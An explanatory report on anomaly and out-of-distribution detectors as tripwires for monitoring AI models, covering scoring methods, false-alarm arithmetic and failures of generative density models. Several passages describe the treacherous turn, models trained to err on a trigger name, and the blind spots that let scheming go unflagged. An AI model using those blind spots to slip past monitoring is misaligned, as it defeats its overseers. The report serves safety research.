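# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection as tripwires for unusual model behaviour

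## What an anomaly detector does and how it can serve as a tripwire

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from examples, scores each new case by how far it departs from them, and raises a flag when the score passes a set limit. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled examples of what it should catch, it doesn't require anyone to describe the anomalies beforehand. AI safety researchers hope to use such detectors to monitor AI models, so that an unusual episode brings in a human or stops the model before harm follows.

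A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when software can't consistently classify what it detects. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, as a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 45 mph. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The label then alternated between vehicle and "other", the category for unknown objects, before changing to bicycle, back to other, and to bicycle again. After each change the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car struck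 her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The sensors had worked, and the software had a label, "other", for objects it could not identify. But the software did not predict a path for these objects, and it treated them as possible obstacles only if they lay directly ahead.

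Many machine-learning models have no label for unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained to sort photographs of food can only answer with a kind of food, so when a user uploads a selfie, it will name a dish. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this example to argue that a trustworthy system should recognise the selfie as foreign and refuse to classify it. Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise consider it a serious threat to reliability when a model is forced to choose a known label.

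### Scores, thresholds and errors

A distribution is all the cases that a source of data can produce, together with how often it produces each. Data are in-distribution if they come from the source that defines normal, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. In semantic shift, a new kind of thing appears, as when a hotdog detector is given a picture of a dog. In covariate shift, the kinds of thing stay the same but the style or domain changes, as when the detector is given a pencil sketch of a hotdog and all the earlier pictures were photographs.

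The boundary of what counts as normal is partly a choice. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are the normal class. A zebra is then an anomaly, while a new breed of horse is a "novelty", a new region of a normal class that changes over time. Some papers distinguish the two terms, and others use them interchangeably.

A detector that monitors an AI model compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour on a trusted set of examples, where people have good reason to believe it behaves as intended. The detector will treat misbehaviour as normal if it slipped into the trusted set, and will flag harmless activity that the set lacks.

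The anomaly score measures how far an input departs from normal. Suppose a detector uses only message length, and messages in the trusted set average 200 words with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 50. A 500-word message is six standard deviations from the average, so its score is 6. Real detectors use hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, and one common score, the Mahalanobis distance, extends the same idea to all of them together.

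A threshold turns the score into a decision, and two rates describe how good the decisions are. The false positive rate is the share of normal examples that the detector flags. Recall is the share of true anomalies that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. (Yang and colleagues count normal cases as the "positives", so in their convention a false positive is an anomaly that slips through.)

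A developer can set the false positive rate using only trusted data. For a rate of about 1%, the developer scores a fresh batch of trusted examples and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The rate will stay at about 1% as long as ordinary use resembles that batch. Measuring recall, however, requires examples of real anomalies. If the detector is meant to catch something nobody has seen yet, those examples don't exist, so researchers have to measure recall on stand-ins.

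Because every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often report a single figure that covers all of them, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\text{score of a random anomaly} > \text{score of a random normal example}\big)$$

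with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every anomaly above every normal example gets 1.0.

### Unusual inputs, activations and mechanisms

A detector attached to a neural network can detect unusual inputs, such as a strange image or text. It can also detect unusual activations, which are the numbers the network computes in its internal layers as it processes the input. Or it can detect an unusual mechanism, meaning that the network reached its output through a different chain of internal steps, even if the output is the same as usual.

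The difference matters because a model can produce a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Suppose a robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, or tampers with the cameras so they keep showing a diamond. If the model accounts for this, it will correctly predict the same picture as before, but the prediction will depend on what the robber did rather than on a stable object in the room. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* notes more generally that a model may handle an innocuous input anomalously, or handle an outlier in the normal way. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the search for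 such changes in the reason behind an output.

Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The name is ordinary, so a detector that read only the text would have little reason to flag it, even though it changes how the model arrives at its answer. Conversely, if a user writes an arithmetic problem in a language that the trusted set lacks, the input is unusual and many activations probably are too, but the model may add the numbers as it always does.

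Activations are a natural place to look for a change of mechanism, which should leave some trace in them. But they also encode the topic, language and style of the text, so a detector on activations can flag text just because its language is unfamiliar. It can also miss a new mechanism that shifts only a few activation values, each within its usual range. How well unusual activations indicate unusual reasons for a model's behaviour is an empirical question.

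### Tripwires and the treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one way to limit what a machine far more intelligent than people can do. In the summary by *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, developers run checks that the system does not know about and switch it off if it exceeds a limit. An account of the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes detectors around a sealed-off AI that pick up attempts to communicate with the outside, regular tests for new or fast-growing abilities, and monitoring of the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final values. Bostrom calls this internal monitoring a content tripwire. Of these tripwires, it is the most similar to a detector that reads activations. He thought tripwires were useful during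 development and alongside other methods, but he worried that an advanced AI might subvert them in a way nobody anticipated, and that developers might lose patience with alarms that keep interrupting their work.

The term has since taken on other meanings. The *Tripwire* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, stays close to Bostrom's, defining a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment and automatically shuts the system down. In AI policy, the word often means a level of capability that triggers a promised precaution, as in Carnegie Endowment (2024). In this report, a tripwire is any check that triggers a response, such as a halt or a human review, when it detects a sign of trouble.

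Bostrom distrusts good behaviour as evidence of safety because of what he named the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he imagines researchers who test an AI in a sandbox, watch it become more cooperative as it grows more intelligent, and therefore release it. A weak AI with aims of its own has reason to cooperate, because misbehaviour would get it shut down or altered. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has that reason, and it acts on its aims without warning. Bostrom adds that the turn need not be planned in advance. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may please him in ordinary ways for years, until it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in his brain would make him happier. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that, whatever test developers design, a dangerous AI that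 recognises the test has an incentive to behave exactly as a safe one would.

An anomaly detector looks attractive because it requires no example of treachery, only a trusted set of ordinary work and the assumption that a model which turns on its developers will do something internally that it did not do before. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu, describes the hope that strange events inside a network will give warning of a treacherous turn. The assumption could fail because a model that was scheming all along may have been scheming on the trusted set as well.

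A flag prevents harm only if it triggers a response. The system can block the output, halt the model, or hand the case to a human, as Yang and colleagues recommend when a self-driving car meets a scene it cannot handle safely. During training, developers can investigate or discard the flagged examples, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic or if people cannot judge the case.

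A poor response can waste a correct detection. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo's software could recognise a flooded road and slow the car, but on faster roads it still let the car drive into the water.

### Rare harm and false alarms

People who design safety systems take the harm from false alarms into account. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second after it detected an imminent collision, without alerting the human operator. The company told the NTSB that it feared violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. In the Tempe crash, that second was most of the time left before impact.

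The price climbs steeply when the thing to be caught is rare. Take one million conversations with an AI model, ten of them harmful, and a detector with 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate. It catches five of the ten. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless conversations, which makes about 10,000 false flags. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of conversations that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

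$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{5}{5 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.05\%$$

or one in about 2,000. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, the pile takes more than 800 hours to read, and five harmful conversations are still not in it.

The detector is still of some use. Harmful conversations are fifty times as common among the flagged ones as in the full million, so a slower and more expensive check could start with those. But a tripwire that halts the model at every flag would halt it about 10,000 times, only five of them for harmful conversations, and Bostrom's impatient developers would surely disconnect it. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in 200,000.

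AUROC compares a random anomaly with a random normal example, so it is the same whether anomalies make up half of the data or ten in a million. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful conversations form two bell curves of equal width. A detector with 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate then has a high AUROC of 0.95. But at a threshold strict enough to raise only five false flags per million, its recall drops to about 2%, and it would most likely miss all ten anomalies. Mallen and Belrose report an AUROC of 0.94 for a detector of untruthful answers. Under the same assumption, that corresponds to roughly 45% recall at a 1% false positive rate, though real scores may not follow bell curves.

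How a detector's scores are distributed can matter more than its AUROC. A detector that ranks nine anomalies in ten above every normal example and the remaining one below them all has an AUROC of 0.90, and it can reach 90% recall with no false flags. A detector that places every anomaly just below the top tenth of normal examples also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches nothing until it has flagged 10% of normal traffic, or about 100,000 false flags in the million conversations. A more useful measure for a tripwire is recall at a false positive rate low enough that people can act on the flags.

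## Scores computed from a trained classifier, 2016 to 2022

The food classifier that names a dish for a selfie will often do so with high confidence. The confidence comes from the last step of its computation. The final layer produces one number for each class, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

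The probabilities add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, so none is left for "none of these". The exponential also turns a modest difference between logits into a probability close to 1. With two classes, a logit 2 higher than the other gives a probability of 88%, and one 5 higher gives more than 99%.

Training widens the gap between the correct logit and the others on the training images, but does not constrain it on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that a classifier separates cats from dogs with a straight line, and its confidence increases with distance from the line. It will be more confident about a point far out on the dog side, where no photograph of any animal lies, than about any real dog. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that confidence can become arbitrarily high in networks built with ReLUs, a common component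 that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces. As an input moves further from the data in one direction, the logits typically end up growing in proportion to the distance, the gap between them grows too, and the confidence approaches 100%.

### Confidence as a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Typeset letters got 92%. Taken at face value, these numbers are useless as a warning. But a detector only has to rank inputs, and the two researchers noticed that confidence on foreign inputs, however high, tends to be lower than on normal ones. Their anomaly score is the largest softmax probability with its sign reversed, so that low confidence gives a high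 score:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

They tested it on anomalies taken from existing datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset, and the detector then had to distinguish that dataset's test examples from another's. Salehi and colleagues credit the paper with introducing both this test and the term "out-of-distribution detection". With CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks) as the normal data, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against noise. With a classifier trained on film reviews, the AUROC was 0.95 against reviews of other products.

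The score performed worse when out-of-distribution inputs resembled in-distribution ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel withheld five of twenty newsgroup topics from a text classifier, and the AUROC for detecting the withheld topics was 0.75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blog posts, the AUROC was 0.61, and the tagger's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%.

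The same score also predicted which ordinary test images the classifier would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. This is useful for catching errors of every kind, but it is a weakness for anomaly detection. A blurry dog that could be a cat gets low confidence, and so does an object of a kind the classifier was never trained on, so the score can't be used to separate them.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the confidence score but changed how to compute it. Their method, ODIN, has two parts. The first divides all logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

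$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A small example shows why this could help. A classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck gives a dog photograph the logits 6, 4 and −4, since dogs look rather like cats and nothing like trucks. It gives an out-of-distribution image the logits 6, 3.3 and 3.3. At the usual temperature of 1, both images have a confidence of 0.88. At $T = 10$, the confidence falls to 0.46 for the dog and 0.40 for the out-of-distribution image. At a low temperature, the score depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and those closest to it. At a high temperature, it depends on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, which is 6 for the dog and 2.7 for the out-of-distribution image. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a real dog photograph from CIFAR-10, and found that the average gap was generally larger for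 in-distribution images.

The second part nudges every pixel of the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class the network predicts. The detector then scores the altered image $\tilde{x}$. The logarithm of the confidence rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the summed size of the gradient, and Liang and colleagues found that gradients tend to be larger for normal images. Normal images therefore gain more from the nudge than foreign ones, and the two groups move apart.

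Most papers on these detectors report FPR95, the share of anomalous images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Subtracting FPR95 from 100% gives the recall at a false positive rate of 5%, a very lenient rate for a tripwire. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and cropped ImageNet pictures as anomalies, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, which raised recall from 65.3% to 95.7%. With a different network and the same data, recall rose less, from 61.1% to 76.6%.

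The improvement nearly disappeared when the anomalies resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a network on eighty of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other twenty as anomalies. Recall on those twenty rose from 15.9% to 18.9%.

ODIN also departs from the idea that a detector should know nothing about the anomalies in advance. For each foreign dataset, Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images set aside from it. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticizes this and proposes a way to choose $\varepsilon$ without foreign data. Liang and colleagues had already argued that it appeared to matter little which foreign images were used for tuning. The next paper in this line of work tested that claim on a harder case.

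### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved the detector away from the output and into the network. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activations in the layer just before the logits. From the $N$ labelled training examples, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, they computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together. The covariance matrix records how widely the activations spread around their class means and how they vary together:

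$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose there is a single class centred on zero, with two uncorrelated activations whose variances are 4 and 1. The point $(4, 0)$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $4^2/4 = 4$, so its distance is 2. The point $(0, 3)$ has a squared distance of $3^2/1 = 9$, so its distance is 3. The first point is further from the centre in Euclidean distance, at 4 against 3, but the second is more unusual because the first activation typically varies by 2 and the second by only 1. The inverse covariance matrix also accounts for correlations between activations, just as a tall, heavy person is more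 normal than a tall, very light one because height and weight are correlated.

Lee and colleagues justified the score by a link to the softmax. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), each with its own mean but all with the same covariance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(\phi-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)\big)$$

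if the classes are equally common. Multiplying out the bracket gives a term $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ that is identical for every class. It cancels when one divides by the sum over classes, and what remains is exactly a softmax over linear functions of the activations, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The term that cancelled is the one that grows as an input moves away from everything. A softmax needs only to know which class is nearest, while the Mahalanobis score keeps the information about how near it is.

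A network that ends in a softmax needn't have Gaussian activations, even though Gaussian activations with a shared covariance lead to a softmax. Lee and colleagues wrote that the activations "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they reported that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as anomalies, the plain score had a recall of 54.5% at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence and 86.6% for ODIN. Either of two additions raised its recall above ODIN's. The first changed the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that lowers the distance, and raised recall to 92.3%. The second took a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network, because earlier layers often separated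 the anomalies better than the last one did, and raised recall to 91.5%. With both additions, recall was 96.4%.

Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the input perturbation using 1,000 images from the dataset they wanted to detect. They recognised that real users would not have such images, so they repeated the tests with substitutes, which were normal images altered slightly to fool the classifier. The results hardly changed for many pairs of datasets but fell sharply for others. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, recall for the Mahalanobis score fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% of the simple confidence score, which needs no tuning. The choice of tuning data therefore matters, at least when the substitutes differ in kind from the anomalies, and part of the success of both methods came from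 tuning on images from the dataset they were meant to detect.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, accepted that examples of anomalies help and asked whether any varied collection of them would do. They trained the classifier to be unsure about a large set of miscellaneous outliers, then tested it on anomalies from other sources. Training minimises

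$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right class a low probability. The second is smallest when the network gives equal probability to all $K$ classes on an outlier $x'$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The anomaly score is still the maximum softmax probability, now computed from a network trained with both terms.

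The outliers for CIFAR classifiers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, after the researchers removed those that also appeared in CIFAR. The outliers for text classifiers were sentences from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the false positive rate at 95% recall, the reverse of FPR95 in the ODIN paper. The rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a classifier of 365 kinds of place. For a classifier of newsgroup topics, the rate at 90% recall fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

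These averages cover anomalies that look nothing like the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers became better at detecting emojis. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number or their resemblance to the test anomalies. Training with 50,000 outlier images worked nearly as well as using the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers came from CIFAR-10's ten classes. Artificial outliers worked less well. When the researchers made them by adding noise to normal images, the network memorised the noise and detected new anomalies no better than before.

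If real outliers differ from the normal data in some trivial way, such as formatting, the network can also satisfy the second term just by detecting the formatting. Hendrycks and colleagues processed their outlier text to look more like the normal text and found that this significantly improved text detectors.

Outlier exposure requires someone to decide what counts as an outlier and collect a varied set of examples, which gives up part of the appeal of anomaly detection. Its results suggest that the set need not include the anomaly one is worried about. But all the test anomalies were unfamiliar pictures or texts, and web images are easy to find in bulk. It isn't obvious what examples one would collect for a model that misbehaves on familiar inputs.

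### Energy

The softmax discards information even before anyone takes its maximum. Add the same number to every logit, and each exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The logits $(5, 1, 1)$ and $(2, -2, -2)$ differ by exactly 3 in each place, so both give a confidence of 0.965. Changing the temperature doesn't separate them either. Liu and colleagues proposed a score that does, the energy:

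$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

The logarithm of the summed exponentials ("log-sum-exp") is 5.04 for the first set of logits and 2.04 for the second. The second input therefore has the higher energy and counts as more anomalous. The two scores are closely related, because

$$\log \max_i p_i = f_{\max} - \log\sum_j e^{f_j}$$

In the example, $5 - 5.036$ and $2 - 2.036$ both equal $-0.036$, the logarithm of 0.965. Softmax confidence therefore doesn't reflect the overall height of the logits, which Liu and colleagues found tends to be greater for normal inputs. They show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number with similar softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

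They also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an input is, because training pushes down the energy of normal examples. But the usual training loss doesn't guarantee this alignment. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an input's logits leaves it unchanged. In their own formula for the gradient, the push down on the energy of the correct class and the pull up on the others have equal total weight. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall height of the logits, and whether that height is informative depends on what networks happen to learn. In practice, it usually seems to be informative.

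For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six sets of anomalies, the energy score raised average recall at a 5% false positive rate from 49.0% to 67.0%, but average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On house-number images, AUROC fell slightly while recall rose from 51.5% to 64.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, recall rose only from 19.6% to 26.4%, while the tuned Mahalanobis score reached 46.0%.

Liu and colleagues then combined energy with outlier exposure. They retrained the network with a penalty on normal images whose energy was above one limit and on outliers whose energy was below another. Average recall for CIFAR-10 reached 96.7%, compared with 91.5% for the original outlier exposure method.

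### Nearest neighbours, and what each score requires

A class mean can be a poor summary of a class. If the activations for "boat" form one clump for yachts and another for container ships, their mean lies in the gap between, where no boat has ever been, and the Mahalanobis score treats that gap as the most normal place of all. Sun and colleagues avoided means altogether in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). Their detector stores the activations of the normal examples, each scaled to length 1, and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them:

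$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}, \qquad s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Using the distance to the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first protects against a stray training example near an anomaly. For vectors of length 1, the distance depends only on the angle between them. The general method is decades old, and Liang and colleagues had described it in 2017 as unreliable for data with as many dimensions as an image. Sun and colleagues applied it to activations, where the network has already largely grouped similar images together.

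The six methods differ a good deal in what they require beyond normal examples for setting the threshold.

| Method | Further data | Access to the model | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| ODIN | Example anomalies for tuning, in the original version | Logits and gradients | A backward pass and a second forward pass |
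| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled normal examples; example anomalies for the tuned version | Activations, and gradients for the pixel nudge | Some matrix arithmetic, plus extra passes for the nudge |
| Outlier exposure | Labelled normal examples and a varied set of outliers | Weights, for retraining | Almost none |
| Energy | None | Logits | Almost none |
| Nearest neighbours | Unlabelled normal examples | Activations | A search through the stored examples |

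If a service reports only probabilities, an outside monitor can compute the first score in the table but not the energy score. Probabilities determine the logits only up to an additive constant, and the energy score measures that constant.

The two distance methods need very different amounts of memory. For a network with 1,024 activations in the relevant layer and a thousand classes, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about two million numbers, for the class means and the covariance matrix. Nearest neighbours requires about a billion for a million training images, but it also works with data that has no class labels.

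### When the length of the activations misleads

The Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis score failed in many later, larger networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the score on two strong classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The anomalies came from NINCO, a dataset whose makers had removed anything belonging to those classes. At a 5% false positive rate, the score detected 69% of the anomalies with one network and 42% with the other, though the second was the better classifier.

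They traced the difference to the length of the activation vector, $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. In a Gaussian with a thousand dimensions, activations above and below average largely offset each other, so the squared length should stay close to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Lengths behaved roughly like this in the network where the detector did well, but in the other they varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, both within classes and between them.

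The Mahalanobis score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so the matrix fits neither the classes with long activations nor those with short ones. As a result, an input with short activations gets a low anomaly score whether it is normal or foreign. When Müller and Hein artificially shortened the activations of foreign images, the detector caught fewer of them, and when they lengthened them it caught more. The failure is worst on images that any person would reject at once. A black or single-coloured image tends to excite the network only weakly, so its activations are short and the detector accepts it as normal. On 17 such simple synthetic tests, where a detector fails if it accepts at least 10% of the images, the Mahalanobis score failed 5 with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third.

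The repair is to scale every activation vector to length 1, for the training examples as well as the new input, before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

With this change, all three networks passed all 17 tests. In the network that had caught 42% of the NINCO anomalies, recall rose to 69%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of anomalies, average recall rose from 57.5% to 65.1%, while nearest neighbours, which also uses vectors of length 1, averaged 51.1%. The most extreme case was a network trained differently, by comparing images with one another. At a 5% false positive rate, the original score caught 4.5% of its anomalies, no better than flagging images at random, and the corrected score caught 55.5%.

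Müller and Hein also tried the correction on an earlier variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the normal data without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance under it:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = s_{\text{Maha}}(x) - (\phi(x)-\mu_0)^\top\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_0)$$

The subtraction removes whatever makes an input unusual in general and leaves what makes it a poor match for its nearest class. The method averaged 58.2% without the subtraction and 61.1% with it.

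Scaling activations to unit length discards their magnitude. The activations $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(3, 4)$ both become $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the method can no longer detect an input that is unusual only in how strongly it activates the network. The energy score depends on similar information. The correction made detection slightly worse in three of the 44 classifiers. Two of these came from a training recipe that already produces activations of nearly the expected length, and for those two the original score had been among the best of all.

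## Why unfamiliar inputs can look probable, 2018 to 2021

For a single Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals $-2\log p(x)$ plus a constant, so flagging distant inputs amounts to flagging inputs with a low probability density. But a Gaussian describes real images badly. A natural improvement is to train a neural network to estimate the density of the normal data and flag inputs with a low estimated density, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. This method needs no class labels, and it seems hard to fool because a density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs. The more probability a model assigns to photographs of dogs, the less remains for everything else.

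By 2018, several kinds of network could estimate such densities for images. Researchers call them generative models, because most can also produce new examples. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs images from a compact code and gives an approximate density. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into something close to Gaussian noise. Its density is the density of that noise, corrected for how much the network stretches space around the image:

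$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

### House numbers and the variance explanation

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained all three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then tested them on SVHN images of house numbers. All three assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images.

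They reported Glow's results in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of values in an image (3,072 here) and fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Over a whole image the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in density. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for the same pair of datasets, which means that, given one image from each, the detector picks the wrong one as the anomaly eleven times in twelve.

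Glow models also gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones when trained on small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), when trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers, and when trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 a lower density. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging five separately trained models barely changed it. Images of a single colour got the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

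Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation. If the foreign data $q$ and the normal data $p^*$ have the same mean, a second-order approximation around that mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean and the two $\Sigma$ are the covariances of the data. Near a peak, the log density curves downward, so data with less variance get a higher average. Take a model that is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and foreign data with half the variance in each. The foreign data's log density is higher by ¼ per dimension, or 768 in total. House numbers do have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and less variance in every colour channel. When the researchers made images greyer, which reduces the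 variance, the density rose.

The approximation is crude and is fully worked out only for flows that stretch space equally for every image, but it correctly predicts the order of the datasets under the ImageNet model.

### Where the samples are

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images, but it never generated anything that looked like a house number. These results don't necessarily conflict.

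In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre. The density at distance $r$ is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is about $e^{500}$ times higher at the centre than where the samples are. Samples still almost never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Halving the distance from 31.6 multiplies the density by about $2^{541}$ but divides the enclosed volume by $2^{1000}$.

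The shell that contains the samples is an example of a typical set, the set of outcomes whose log density is close to the average. An input at the centre has the highest possible density and is nonetheless very unusual. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their score is

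$$s_{\text{typ}} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat{H}\right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from normal images that they had kept out of training.

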